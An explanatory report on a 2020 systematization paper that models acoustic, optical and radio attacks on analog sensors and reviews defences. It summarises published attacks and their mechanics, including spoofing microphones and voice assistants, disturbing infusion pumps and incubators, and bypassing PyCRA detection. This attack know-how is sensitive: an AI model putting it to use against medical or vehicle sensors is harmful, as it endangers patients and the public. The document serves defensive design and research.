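# "SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security" (Yan, Shin, Bolton, Xu, Kim and Fu, 2020)

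## What a transduction attack is, and what the paper set out to do

*SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* is a paper about attacks that use sound, light, radio waves or magnetic fields to falsify what a sensor reports. Six researchers published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2020: Chen Yan and Wenyuan Xu of Zhejiang University, Hocheol Shin and Yongdae Kim of KAIST in South Korea, and Connor Bolton and Kevin Fu of the University of Michigan. "SoK" stands for systematization of knowledge, a type of security paper that organises and evaluates existing research instead of reporting a new attack or defence.

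In the six years or so before the paper, researchers had used sound to upset the gyroscope that keeps a drone level, lasers to create false points in the view of a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light), and radio waves to put false audio into a microphone. Several of the six people who wrote the paper had worked on these attacks. Fu, Kim and Xu were among those who injected signals into microphones and cardiac devices by radio in 2013, and Shin and Kim were among those who disrupted drones with sound in 2015.

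Manufacturers, meanwhile, fixed each vulnerability after somebody found it. Yan and colleagues call this a game of cat and mouse and want sensor engineers to address the problem at the design stage. Their stated aims are to make the risk to a sensor design easier to quantify, to predict new attacks, and to establish design patterns for defence. Engineers already describe sensor components with transfer functions, which are mathematical descriptions of how a component's output depends on its input. The paper's approach is "minimalist" because it adds only a little notation for an attacker's signals.

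### From stimulus to reading

The measurand is the quantity a sensor is meant to measure, and the stimulus is the physical signal through which that quantity reaches the sensor. For an accelerometer, the measurand is acceleration and the stimulus is force. For a thermocouple, the measurand is temperature and the stimulus is heat. The definition of an attack depends on the difference between the two, although they are often so closely related that nobody needs to separate them.

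A passive sensor, such as a microphone, measures a stimulus that is already present. An active sensor emits its own stimulus and measures what comes back, as lidars do with laser light and ultrasonic distance sensors do with sound.

In either case the signal then passes through a signal conditioning chain. In a microphone, the transducer comes first and turns sound into a small voltage. An amplifier increases the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) samples the result at regular intervals and outputs numbers. Some real designs have several amplifiers, some have no filter, and some put a filter in front of the transducer.

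Yan and colleagues cite a list of more than 370 types of sensor. They differ mostly in their transducers, while the circuits that process the transducer's output look much alike. An amplifier weakness in a microphone may therefore also appear in a thermocouple, which makes a general model of sensor attacks plausible.

The components also share a weakness that the paper calls the "chain of blind trust". Designers build each stage as though its input were valid. An amplifier enlarges any voltage at its input, whether the transducer produced it or a radio transmitter induced it, and later stages cannot distinguish the two.

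### The definition and the attacker

The term "transduction attack" comes from a 2018 article by Fu and Xu in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They used it for attacks that "exploit a vulnerability in the physics of a sensor" to manipulate its output or cause errors. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen considered the term for their 2020 survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, but decided against it. They wrote that it had not caught on and did not make clear that an attacker may target the connection between the sensor and the rest of the system.

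The 2020 definition addresses the second complaint. Yan and colleagues define a transduction attack as one in which an attacker emits physical signals that the sensor's circuitry turns into malicious analog signals. The conversion can happen in the transducer or in another part, such as a wire that acts as an antenna. The definition covers signals of the kind the sensor measures, such as infrared light aimed at a lidar, as well as other kinds, such as radio waves aimed at a microphone.

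The attacker has one of two goals, denial of service or spoofing. In denial of service, the sensor yields no usable measurement. For example, a loud tone near a gyroscope's resonant frequency, at which its moving parts vibrate most strongly, makes the output look random, and a drone that depends on the gyroscope may be unable to fly properly. In spoofing, the sensor gives a wrong reading that looks legitimate. In one demonstration, sound produced false acceleration readings in a phone that steered a toy car by its tilt, and the car drove while the phone lay still.

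The attacker works only on analog signals, so the paper does not cover forged messages on a car's internal network. The attacker cannot tamper with the victim's sensor, but can obtain similar sensors and reverse engineer their operating frequencies, bandwidth and signal format. *SenTrojan* (2026) drops the restriction on tampering. Its adversary hides extra circuitry in a sensor before deployment and activates it afterwards with a crafted physical signal.

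This threat model gives distance little attention because an attacker can usually increase range by using more power. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is true only up to a point. In the figures that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen collected, most of the experiments that took control of accelerometers with sound worked from 10 centimetres, at 110 decibels. An attack on gyroscopes reached 7.8 metres, with up to 135 decibels. Ultrasonic voice commands, which people cannot hear, reached 19.8 metres at 1.5 watts, but became audible above that power. Ignoring range is reasonable for a designer who wants to know what could go wrong, but a model that does so is little help in judging how likely an attack is in practice.

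### Where the definition stops

The paper leaves out attacks that change the measurand itself. Pointing a hairdryer at a thermocouple raises the reading, but the reading is correct because the air around the sensor really is hot. The paper excludes fake fingers on fingerprint readers for the same reason, along with melamine in milk, which raises the nitrogen content that a test measures. Yan and colleagues also argue that these problems are normally fixed in the wider system, for example by checking that the finger is alive or testing separately for protein, while their subject is sensor design.

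By contrast, an attacker who sends false pulses to a lidar alters the stimulus (reflected light) but not the measurand (distance). The lidar registers the pulses as echoes, although no object has moved.

Cameras are harder to classify. Their row in the paper's table of attacks lists light within the intended frequency band, saturation, and denial of service as the outcome. Saturation means that a component has reached its limit, so a stronger input no longer raises the output. The attacker dazzles the camera, but the light really is there, just as the hot air is. The paper does not argue why this counts as a transduction attack, so the analysis that follows is this report's own.

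If the camera's measurand is the light that falls on each pixel, a laser changes the measurand and should not count as a transduction attack, just as heating a thermocouple with a hairdryer should not. If the measurand is the appearance of the scene ahead, the laser adds to the stimulus without changing the scene, so it does count. But by the same reasoning, if the thermocouple's measurand is the temperature of the room, heating the sensor with the hairdryer also counts.

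The distinction between stimulus and measurand settles the lidar case but not the camera case, and metrology's definition of *measurand* does not resolve the latter. JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines a measurand as the "quantity intended to be measured", where an earlier edition had the quantity "subject to measurement". The 2020 paper's wording is close to the newer version. That definition depends on somebody's intention, so it gives no answer until a designer writes down what the camera is for.

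Two other considerations in the paper better separate dazzling a camera from heating a thermocouple. The first is that the paper ties trustworthiness to whether a measurement reflects reality. A saturated pixel fails that test on either reading of the measurand, because it gives the same maximum value for any light above its limit, while the warm thermocouple still follows the temperature. The second is practical. A sensor designer can add a circuit that detects saturation, but no thermocouple can distinguish a hairdryer from a hot day. So dazzling belongs in the table, and a misleading picture projected onto a road, which a camera records faithfully, does not. Oddly, this means a heat source would count as a transduction attack only if it were strong enough to drive the thermocouple's amplifier to its limit.

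Other researchers set the boundary differently. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen agree about heat (their example is an open flame) but exclude false lidar echoes, because the attacker succeeds by getting a signal to the sensor before the true reflection, which requires no hardware flaw. They also exclude visible light against cameras but include infrared and ultraviolet. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which Yan and Xu co-wrote, includes blinding a camera with a laser but excludes lidar spoofing.

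### What earlier frameworks offered

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "out-of-band". Yan and colleagues use it for frequencies outside the range that a sensor is supposed to measure, such as ultrasound at a microphone built for 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen use it more broadly, for manipulation through any interface not intended for communication, including radio waves picked up by a circuit with no aerial. Their survey traces which papers influenced which, names five sources of vulnerability (resonance, nonlinearity, improper filtering, poor shielding and insecure algorithms) and marks which of them contributed to each attack. It does not give the order in which they affect a signal inside the sensor, and an engineer with a new design could use it as a checklist but hardly as a model.

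A mathematical framework did exist. Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, split a system into two transfer functions. One describes how an outside signal gets into the circuit, and the other what the ADC then does to it. Their attacker may transmit anything up to a fixed peak voltage. They defined security by what such an attacker fails to do:

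| What the attacker tries to do | Name of the attack | Name of the security if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disturb the readings beyond normal error | Existential injection | Universal security |
| Make one chosen waveform appear in the output | Selective injection | Selective security against that waveform |
| Make any waveform appear that the ADC can represent | Universal injection | Existential security |

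The names for attacks and for security levels run in opposite order because the easiest attack is the hardest to rule out. A system that nobody can even disturb has the strongest guarantee, so its security is called "universal". A system has only "existential" security if there is at least one waveform the attacker cannot produce. The terminology follows cryptographers' classification of attacks on digital signatures.

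Universal security has an exact form. Let E be the gap between the true analog value and the ADC's output at a sampling moment, Q the largest rounding error of the ADC, and N⁻¹(p) the size that random noise stays within with probability p. The system is universally secure at level ε, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, if every signal that the attacker may send satisfies

Pr[E ≥ Q + N⁻¹((1 + ε)/2)] ≤ (1 + ε)/2

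For example, a 10-bit ADC with a range of 5 volts has a rounding error Q of at most 5/2¹¹ volts, or about 2.4 millivolts. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt and ε is 0.9, the noise term is 1.96 millivolts and the error threshold is about 4.4 millivolts. The system counts as secure if no permitted signal makes the error reach that threshold in more than 95% of the samples taken during the attack. This definition is lenient, since even at ε = 0, the strictest setting, a system can count as secure when an attacker disturbs half of the samples. Giechaskiel and colleagues chose 50% as the minimum so that noise alone would never register as an attack.

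Yan et al. also tested the definitions on a Motorola smartphone by feeding signals into its headphone jack by wire. For each type of attack they calculated a critical threshold, the value of ε below which the attack succeeds, so a figure nearer 1 is better for the attacker. The threshold was 0.892 for simply disturbing the output and 0.562 for producing a pure 1 kHz tone, the lower figure reflecting distortion in the tone. Distorted speech still worked. At 0.6 volts, the phrase "OK Google" woke the phone in all ten trials on each of 26 carrier frequencies, and a full command to switch on the flashlight succeeded on 23 of them. A phone has to understand people in noisy rooms, so it also tolerates distortion in an attacker's signal.

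Yan and colleagues knew both works but saw that engineers still had no simple language for comparing how well different sensors resist attack. They wrote that the survey covers transduction attacks only in part, and that the framework describes the security of ADCs at high input frequencies. The first description is fair, since the survey leaves out lidar spoofing. The second is somewhat too narrow, since the framework's circuit function can also represent shielding or the acoustic resonance of a moving part.

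The two models differ mainly in how finely they divide the sensor. The older one has only two functions, so the wire, amplifier and filter are each absorbed into one or the other, and a designer can't tell from a poor score alone which component to change. The 2020 model gives every component its own function, so an engineer can recognise the same amplifier flaw in two unrelated sensors. The older framework went further on measurement. It included an algorithm and scores for a commercially available phone, whereas the 2020 paper reports no experiments of its own and scores no device.

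## The formal model and the steps of an attack

Yan and colleagues offer a notation in place of measurements. It describes a sensor one component at a time and then adds the attacker. Each component is a function with two inputs, a legitimate signal x and noise n, and its output becomes the input of the next component:

xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Noise includes random fluctuations in the electronics and outside interference. In the simplest case, the noise adds to the signal and the component is linear. An ideal amplifier then has the function xᵢ₊₁ = c₀ + c₁(xᵢ + nᵢ), where c₁ is the gain and c₀ is a fixed offset. Most real components are nonlinear. A photodiode's response is logarithmic, a thermistor's is exponential, and the function for some silicon sensors includes a squared term.

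A sensor with m components is a nest of such functions, y = fₘ(… f₂(f₁(x₁, n₁), n₂) …, nₘ). The paper shortens this to

y = f(x₁, n)

where x₁ is the stimulus, n is the list of noise inputs and y is the reading.

So far this is standard signal processing. Engineers often write transfer functions in the Laplace domain, which suits linear systems and shows how they respond over time. Yan and colleagues instead relate input values directly to output values, because the attacks mostly exploit static flaws such as nonlinearity. This form is less suited to filters, whose output also depends on the recent past of their input. The general notation can represent this dependence, but the paper gives a transfer function for only two of its five shaping steps.

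### The sensor under attack

The attacker emits physical signals, and aᵢ is the one that affects component i. To act as noise there, it has to reach the sensor and turn into the kind of signal that the component handles. An unintended transfer function hᵢ describes both the journey and the conversion, so that a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ). The reading becomes

y = f(x₁, n + a′)

The surroundings are part of h. In *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013), the attack worked from 1 to 2 metres away in open air, stopping cardiac devices from pacing. The range fell to under 5 centimetres when the sensing leads were in salt water, to approximate a human body. The salt water changed h, even though the devices' amplifiers and filters stayed the same.

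The attacker works backwards from the desired reading ŷ. The paper calls this calculation the adversary transfer function g:

a = g(ŷ, k, x̃₁, x̃₀)

Here k is the attacker's knowledge of the sensor, and x̃₁ is the attacker's own measurement of the stimulus. The last input, x̃₀, is a measurement of the signal that an active sensor emits. An attacker who wants a microphone to pick up false speech in a silent room can ignore x̃₁, because no real sound would interfere. To make a lidar report a false wall, the attacker may need x̃₀ to time the false echo.

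The expected error e = |ỹ − ŷ|, where ỹ is the sensor's actual reading and ŷ is the reading the attacker wants, measures how far the attack misses its target. Suppose a room is at 20 degrees, an attacker wants the thermometer to show 30, and it shows 28. The error e is 2, although the thermometer is wrong by 8. An attacker tries to make e small, and a designer tries to keep it large. The measure suits spoofing better than denial of service, because an attacker who only wants useless readings has no target ŷ. Giechaskiel and colleagues avoided this problem for simple disruption by measuring error from the true value.

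In the paper's list of notation, f, x, n and y are established terms, as is h, which the usual sensor model omits for simplicity. The new terms are the attacker's signals a and a′, the function g and its inputs. Mathematically, then, an attack is more noise, except that somebody chooses it. A designer can average out random noise, but an attacker can put a signal exactly where the circuit handles it worst.

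### Getting a signal into the sensor

Yan and colleagues divide the steps of an attack into signal injection, which every attack needs, and measurement shaping, which some attacks can skip. The attacker begins injection by choosing an entry point.

An attacker who enters at or before the intended transducer can use the kind of signal the transducer accepts, such as light for a lidar or ultrasound for an ultrasonic distance sensor. Sound also works on a MEMS accelerometer, a chip in which a microscopic mass moves on springs, because sound waves push the mass as real acceleration does. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues shook an accelerometer at 70 Hz while playing sound at it. The output was the sum of the two motions, which supports the model's treatment of an attack as added noise.

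After the transducer, the attacker needs a component that unintentionally converts signals, usually a wire that acts as an antenna. The best place for it is before the first amplifier, where the legitimate signal is weakest. Foo Kune and colleagues give the signal between a microphone and its amplifier as about 1 millivolt, so a similar voltage from a radio transmitter can interfere with it. The same interference would not affect a digital chip that runs at 2 volts and treats anything above 1 volt as a one.

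The signal's amplitude and frequency then determine how much of it gets in. When the distance doubles, an attacker needs four times the radio power for the same effect, but can partly compensate by transmitting at the target's resonant frequency. Both wires and moving parts have resonant frequencies. The standard way to find a resonant frequency is to sweep through a range of frequencies on a similar device. In the accelerometer tests, two copies of each of 20 models behaved alike, so what an attacker learns from one copy probably applies to another.

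The best frequency for injection may lie outside the band that the sensor measures. For example, a short wire picks up radio waves far better than signals at audible frequencies. Injecting an in-band signal can therefore take more power, but the signal needs no conversion afterwards, and a filter cannot remove it without also removing legitimate readings. An out-of-band signal must be converted to an in-band one, and most of the shaping steps do this.

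### Intermodulation: a toy example and the microphone attack

Intermodulation distortion creates new frequencies when a signal passes through a nonlinear component. Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A component has the output x + 0.1x², and its input consists of two tones, at 30 and 31 kHz, each with an amplitude of 0.5. Both are too high for people to hear. The squared term multiplies the tones together, and the product of two cosines contains their difference frequency and their sum frequency in equal parts. The 1 kHz difference tone therefore has an amplitude of 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × ½ = 0.025. A later low-pass filter, which ideally removes everything above 20 kHz, lets it through:

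| Frequency | Amplitude after the component | Amplitude after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a constant offset) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 kHz | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 30 and 31 kHz | 0.5 each | 0 |
| 60 and 62 kHz | 0.0125 each | 0 |
| 61 kHz | 0.025 | 0 |

The filter has removed the two original tones and left an audible 1 kHz tone that was never in the air. If the filter had come first, it would have removed both tones before they could mix. The effect also weakens quickly with distance. In open space, doubling the distance halves the amplitude of both inputs, which cuts the amplitude of the 1 kHz tone to a quarter.

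The paper's own case study is the radio attack on microphones by Foo Kune and colleagues, which follows the same arithmetic at much higher frequencies. The room is quiet, so x₁ and n are close to zero. The radio signal a₂ enters at the wire in front of the amplifier. In the model, h₂ describes the wire as an antenna and f₂ describes the amplifier. The attacker varies the strength of a radio carrier in step with the desired sound m(t), as an AM radio station does. At the amplifier's input this gives

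v(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πf_c t)

where f_c is the carrier frequency. If the amplifier's output is Av + Bv², the low-frequency part of the squared term is

B/2 + B·m(t) + (B/2)·m(t)²

The middle term is the desired sound. In the toy example, the 30 kHz tone corresponds to the carrier, and the 31 kHz tone corresponds to one of the frequencies that the sound adds next to the carrier.

The last term also passes through the low-pass filter, although Foo Kune and colleagues write that only m(t) remains. For a pure tone of amplitude 1, it adds a second tone at twice the frequency and a quarter of the strength. The distortion evidently did little to make speech less intelligible. On an intelligibility index from 0 to 1, three devices averaged 0.72 for audio injected by radio and 0.69 for audio from a loudspeaker. The radio signal bypassed the mechanical limits of the microphone, which may explain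 its slightly higher score. During a phone call, the researchers also injected keypad tones that entered a card number into a bank's automated system.

*DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the radio carrier with ultrasound and the wire with the microphone itself. Engineers already knew that amplifiers were nonlinear, but it was unclear whether microphones were too. The team measured the signal as it left the microphone, before it reached the amplifier, and found the audible tone already there. The formula is the same as for the radio attack, but h and the component that does the mixing are different.

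The constant offset in the table matters for other sensors, such as thermometers, whose circuits represent temperature as a steady voltage. In *Trick or Heat?* (2019), Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues used radio signals to produce such an offset in the amplifiers of temperature sensors. They made an infant incubator heat its cabin to 38.5 °C or cool it to 29 °C without setting off the temperature alarms.

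### The other shaping steps

Envelope detection is another way to recover a sound from its carrier. A diode passes current in only one direction, and a capacitor smooths what gets through, so the output follows the outline of the carrier's peaks. Many circuits contain both parts to protect against static electricity. The published evidence is weaker than the 2020 paper suggests. In the 2013 study, Foo Kune and colleagues found capacitors but no diode in front of a microphone's amplifier, although Yan and colleagues write that the study found pairs of capacitors and diodes. Foo Kune and colleagues argued that the amplifier did the diode's job by forcing the current to flow one way. They recovered a tone from that circuit board, but this alone does not show whether envelope detection or intermodulation in the amplifier produced it.

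Aliasing happens in the ADC. If samples are too far apart, a fast wave goes through one or more whole cycles between them and looks slow. The apparent frequency is the difference between the true frequency and the nearest multiple of the sampling rate, so a 5,020 Hz tone sampled at 1,000 Hz reads as 20 Hz. A tone at an exact multiple reads as a constant, because every sample falls at the same point in the wave's cycle.

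Trippel and colleagues used this to turn vibration from sound into a steady false acceleration, and varied the sound until the output traced the word "WALNUT". They kept control for only one or two seconds on chips with slightly irregular sampling intervals, but for tens of seconds on chips with more regular sampling, so a more precise converter was easier to attack.

Filtering, as a shaping step, exploits the gap between an ideal filter, which removes all frequencies above its cut-off, and a real one, which only weakens those just above it. In 15 of the 20 accelerometer models that Trippel and colleagues tested, sound at a resonant frequency made the readings fluctuate because the filter let the signal through or the sensor had no filter. Software settings can widen the gap. *Injected and Delivered* (2018) describes a sensor whose analog filter has a cut-off of 4 kHz, half the maximum sampling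 rate. If an app selects a sampling rate of 4 kHz, the ADC can represent frequencies only up to 2 kHz, but the analog filter still passes everything up to 4 kHz.

The 2020 paper also uses "filtering" in a different sense. It describes the radio attack on microphones as intermodulation followed by filtering, although the filter in that attack may work perfectly, as it does in the toy example. The paper applies the term inconsistently, since its main table marks filtering for the radio attack but not for the ultrasonic one, while a later list shows both attacks ending in filtering. A designer needs to know which meaning applies, because a sharper filter in the same place would help the accelerometer but not the microphone.

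Saturation works through the strength of the attack signal instead of its frequency. Park, Son and colleagues (2016), in *This ain't your dose*, used it against a medical infusion pump that counts drops of fluid as they interrupt an infrared beam. A strong, steady infrared source kept the receiver at its maximum whether or not a drop fell. The attacker therefore did not need to know exactly when each drop would fall and how much it would dim the beam, as they would to hide it with a matching flash. The pump missed drops and delivered up to 3.33 times the intended amount of fluid over ten minutes.

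An attacker can also use saturation to produce a chosen reading. If an amplifier cuts off one side of a wave more than the other, the average of the wave is no longer zero. A low-pass filter removes the wave and keeps the average, so a motionless accelerometer reports constant acceleration. Thirteen of the 20 models in *WALNUT* gave readings shifted in this way.

### The table of attacks

Yan and colleagues sort published attacks on 15 types of sensor by these steps. The table below condenses theirs and keeps their label "probable" for entries they inferred.

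| Sensor | Attacker's signal | Entry point | Band | Shaping steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Light | Before transducer | In | Saturation, or none | Denial of service, or spoofing |
| Radar; ultrasonic distance sensor | Radio; ultrasound | Before | In | Saturation (probable), or none | Denial of service, or spoofing |
| Camera | Light | Before | In | Saturation | Denial of service |
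| Drop counter | Infrared light | Before | In | Saturation | Both |
| Magnetic encoder (wheel speed) | Magnetic field | Before | In | None | Both |
| Optical flow sensor | Light | Before | In | None | Spoofing |
| Pacemaker lead; defibrillator lead | Radio | After | In | None | Spoofing |
| Gyroscope | Sound | Before | Out | Filtering, alone or with aliasing | Denial of service, or spoofing |
| Accelerometer | Sound | Before | Out | Filtering, alone or with aliasing or saturation | Denial of service, or spoofing |
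| Hard disk shock sensor | Sound | Before | Out | Filtering; saturation (probable) | Denial of service |
| Microphone | Radio | After | Out | Filtering, with intermodulation, envelope detection or aliasing | Spoofing |
| Microphone | Ultrasound | Before | Out | Intermodulation; saturation (probable) when jamming | Both |
| Infrared sensor | Radio | After | Out | Saturation; filtering (probable) | Both (probable) |
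| Touchscreen | Electric field | Before | Not given | Filtering (probable) | Both |

Attacks on the nine sensors with in-band signals use either saturation or no shaping step, while every out-of-band attack needs at least one shaping step. The model's vocabulary therefore describes attacks on microphones and motion sensors in the most detail, because the attacker has to convert a frequency. For seven sensors, the table records spoofing by injection alone. These include lidars and pacemaker leads, whose entries are much the same although spoofing them takes quite different skills.

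### Limits that the paper admits

Yan and colleagues acknowledge part of this gap. Some attacks on active sensors succeed through timing, but the model has no shaping step for it. A lidar calculates distance from the time light takes to reach an object and return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a false echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later places an object 15 metres farther away. In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) relayed signals to a lidar in a way that could make false objects appear closer than the attacker's own device. The model represents this as injected light and has no separate term for the attacker's choice of delay, which determines where the object appears. Yan and colleagues suggest adding steps for timing and frequency shifts but do not define them.

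The transfer functions are also often known only approximately, and h is the hardest to determine. A rule of thumb puts a wire's resonant wavelength at four times its length. It predicted the right range for a headset in the 2013 study, but on a circuit board the wires were about one-sixth the length the rule required. Giechaskiel and colleagues note that two circuits with the same parts and layout area can respond differently if the parts sit in different positions, though frequency sweeps can measure the response. Tu and colleagues fed signals into their test circuit by wire because they could not accurately predict the path and strength of signals induced by radio.

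Yan et al. respond that inaccurate functions seldom make an attack less effective, especially when the attacker does not need very accurate control. This is plausible, and an attacker who can see the sensor's readings can correct a poor estimate by trial and error. But it does not help the designer, who wants to calculate e before building the sensor, so the uncertainty hinders the paper's aim of quantifying risk more than it impedes attacks.

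Finally, the model assumes that an attack changes the inputs of the functions but not the functions themselves. Heating a temperature-sensitive component could break this assumption, and so could interference on an amplifier's power line, for which the paper cites *Trick or Heat?* by Tu and colleagues. That example partly fits the model already. Tu and colleagues showed that radio signals could enter through the sensor's wire as well as through shared power lines. The squared term predicts the offset from signals that enter through the wire, but the chain of functions does not include the power-line connection. Xiao and colleagues later treated the power supply as a separate component of the sensor.

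Hidden circuitry raises the same problem before a sensor is switched on, because the device's actual function then differs from the one in its datasheet. *SenTrojan* tested such changes on 14 sensors that use six physical principles. One of its two designs adds very few parts because it relies on nonlinearity and similar effects that the sensor already has.

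## Defences, and the argument that blocking one step is enough

Yan and colleagues divide defences into detection, which reports an attack, and prevention, which reduces its effect on the reading. Detection can switch the system into a fail-safe mode or trigger another defence, but it does not correct the reading.

### Detection

A detector leaves the sensor's own functions unchanged and adds one whose output is yes or no:

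χ(x′, n + a′) = 1 during an attack, and 0 otherwise

Here x′ lists the signals at every stage of the chain, from the stimulus to the reading. The equation describes a perfect detector, which misses no attacks and raises no false alarms. A real detector receives signal, noise and interference already mixed together. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen write that the conversion of a physical quantity into an analog signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated", so detectors look for side effects of an attack.

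Some side effects of an attack are easy to detect. For example, a microphone beside a gyroscope can pick up the loud tone that makes the gyroscope resonate, without disturbing its normal operation. A saturation detector checks whether the combined strength of the signal and interference at a component exceeds a threshold.

Intermodulation leaves subtler traces. Zhang and colleagues, who attacked microphones with ultrasound, suggested checking the strength of recorded speech between 500 Hz and 1 kHz. Roy and colleagues proposed looking below 50 Hz. Traces may appear there because the leftover term m(t)² in the formula for the radio attack on microphones mixes the frequencies of speech with one another. This mixing produces signals at the differences between those frequencies, which can be very low when two frequencies are close together.

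A system can also detect an attack by acting and checking the response. Foo Kune and colleagues proposed that a cardiac device stimulate the heart and check whether its lead picks up the expected signal. An active sensor can use its own emissions similarly. Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced the best-known method, PyCRA (physical challenge-response authentication), in 2015. The sensor switches off its emitter at random moments. Without an emission there should be no echo, so a signal received during the pause points to an attacker.

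An extended version of the work, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016), reports that PyCRA reliably detected attacks on magnetic wheel-speed encoders and helped the sensor withstand them. PyCRA also detected eavesdropping on RFID, the short-range radio system in contactless cards and tags.

The method depends on timing, however, because the attacker can observe the emitter too. If the false signal stops before the sensor takes its next sample, there is nothing to detect. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, implemented PyCRA on a medical drop counter and bypassed it completely with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude electrical components. The 2020 paper, which Shin and Kim co-wrote, still uses random pauses as its main example of this type of detection and says that "attackers with higher capabilities"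 may overcome them. That understates the weakness, given how little hardware the bypass needed.

### Prevention

To prevent an attack from affecting the reading, a designer can modify a component, add one, or combine several chains. For a modified component f′ᵢ, the paper requires that

|f′ᵢ(xᵢᵃᵈᵛ, nᵢ + a′ᵢ) − xᵢ₊₁| ≪ |fᵢ(xᵢᵃᵈᵛ, nᵢ + a′ᵢ) − xᵢ₊₁|

where xᵢᵃᵈᵛ is the component's input during the attack and xᵢ₊₁ is the output it would have without one. In words, the attack must cause a much smaller error in the improved component than in the old one. An added component has to meet the same condition for the reading of the whole sensor. The table below condenses the paper's list of preventive methods.

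| Method | Step it blocks | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barrier | Injection | Addition |
| Narrower field of view, listening time or frequency band | Injection before the transducer | Modification or addition |
| Adaptive filter | Injection | Addition |
| Random transmission | Injection | Modification or addition |
| Low-pass, high-pass or band-pass filter | Intermodulation, filtering, aliasing | Modification or addition |
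| Random or out-of-phase sampling | Aliasing | Modification |
| Better components | Varies | Modification |
| Sensor fusion | Varies | Fusion or modification |

Shielding keeps the attacker's signal out of the sensor. A metal enclosure protects wires from radio waves, damping material absorbs sound, and an optical shield can protect a drop counter. A lidar has to receive its own echoes, so its designer can only reduce its exposure, for example by narrowing the receiver's field of view or filtering out other wavelengths.

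Ordinary filters weaken unwanted frequencies before they can mix or alias. An adaptive filter measures the interference and subtracts it. For example, a second wire beside a microphone can pick up the attacker's radio signal but not the sound, which gives the circuit a reference to subtract. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, object that the reference is measured some distance from the affected part, so its amplitude is slightly different. The subtraction therefore leaves some of the attack behind.

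Random sampling counters aliasing. When the intervals between samples are irregular, a tone at an exact multiple of the average sampling rate produces fluctuating readings instead of a constant one, so the attacker can disturb the sensor but not easily control its output. Trippel and colleagues also proposed out-of-phase sampling, which pairs samples half a cycle of the resonant frequency apart so that the false wave cancels. Barua and Al Faruque note that neither method removes a constant false signal or helps once the sensor is saturated.

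Better components can address several steps. An amplifier with a wider range is harder to saturate, and designers can move a gyroscope's resonant frequency to a band where interference matters less. Such changes usually raise production costs. Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors, from several wavelengths, or from one sensor over time. For example, an ultrasonic distance sensor can reject an echo that does not recur consistently across several pulses.

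### Why the position of a filter matters

In the toy example of intermodulation, two inaudible tones at 30 and 31 kHz produced a false 1 kHz tone in a component with the output x + 0.1x². A designer could use a filter that cuts the amplitude of both tones tenfold but leaves audible frequencies unchanged.

| Position of the filter | Amplitude of each tone at the component | False 1 kHz tone in the output |
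|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Before the component | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| After the component | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The filter reduces the false tone a hundredfold if it is placed in front of the component, because the tone's amplitude depends on the product of the two inputs and the filter makes each ten times smaller. It has no effect on the false tone if it is placed behind the component, since the tone is by then an ordinary audible frequency.

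Yan and colleagues warn that strong filters can hide the traces of an attack if the intermodulation or saturation happens before the filter. In the later position, for example, a filter removes what is left of the 30 and 31 kHz tones, which a circuit further down the chain could have used to detect the attack.

Real sensors often have the unfavourable order, with the amplifier receiving the raw signal before the low-pass filter does. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves*, this order is typical in phone accelerometers. A sharper filter would therefore not prevent the amplifier from saturating.

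The favourable order also does not guarantee protection against radio waves, which can enter at more than one place. Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 publications on attacks and defences in *SoK: Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks*. They note that even a very expensive filter can leave a short stretch of wire exposed. If that stretch lies between the filter and the amplifier, the attacker's signal bypasses the filter.

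### Predictive defence

Yan and colleagues suggest two ways to protect a new sensor before anyone has attacked it. In predictive attack defence, the designer lists every attack the model predicts could work and makes sure at least one defence stops each. In predictive step defence, the designer mitigates every known injection and shaping step the sensor allows.

If a microphone is vulnerable to radio waves and ultrasound, a designer can defend against both attacks by shielding the wires and making the transducer insensitive to ultrasound. But the amplifier is still nonlinear, so an attacker who finds another way to inject a high-frequency signal can still use intermodulation. Predictive step defence would require addressing the amplifier's nonlinearity as well.

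The case for predictive step defence has two premises:

1. An attack succeeds only if every step in its chain succeeds.
2. A designer can mitigate every known step.

The paper concludes that an attacker would need a chain entirely of newly discovered steps, since a single known step would make the attack fail. The first premise is true almost by definition, because the chain is the list of steps the attack needs. The inference is also valid if "mitigate" means "stop".

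The paper's formulas do not establish that blocking one step is enough. The sign ≪ means that the remaining error is much smaller, not zero, and the formula sets no limit on its size. The formula also compares the old and new designs under the same attack signal, although the attacker can choose a new signal once the design has changed. In the toy example, the filter in front of the component reduces the false tone a hundredfold. An attacker can restore it in full by increasing the amplitude of both input tones tenfold, which takes a hundred times the power.

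The second premise also has gaps. The paper's table of defences lists no remedy for envelope detection, although better components or fusion might help in particular cases. A filter in front of the diode should help too, for the same reason it helps against intermodulation.

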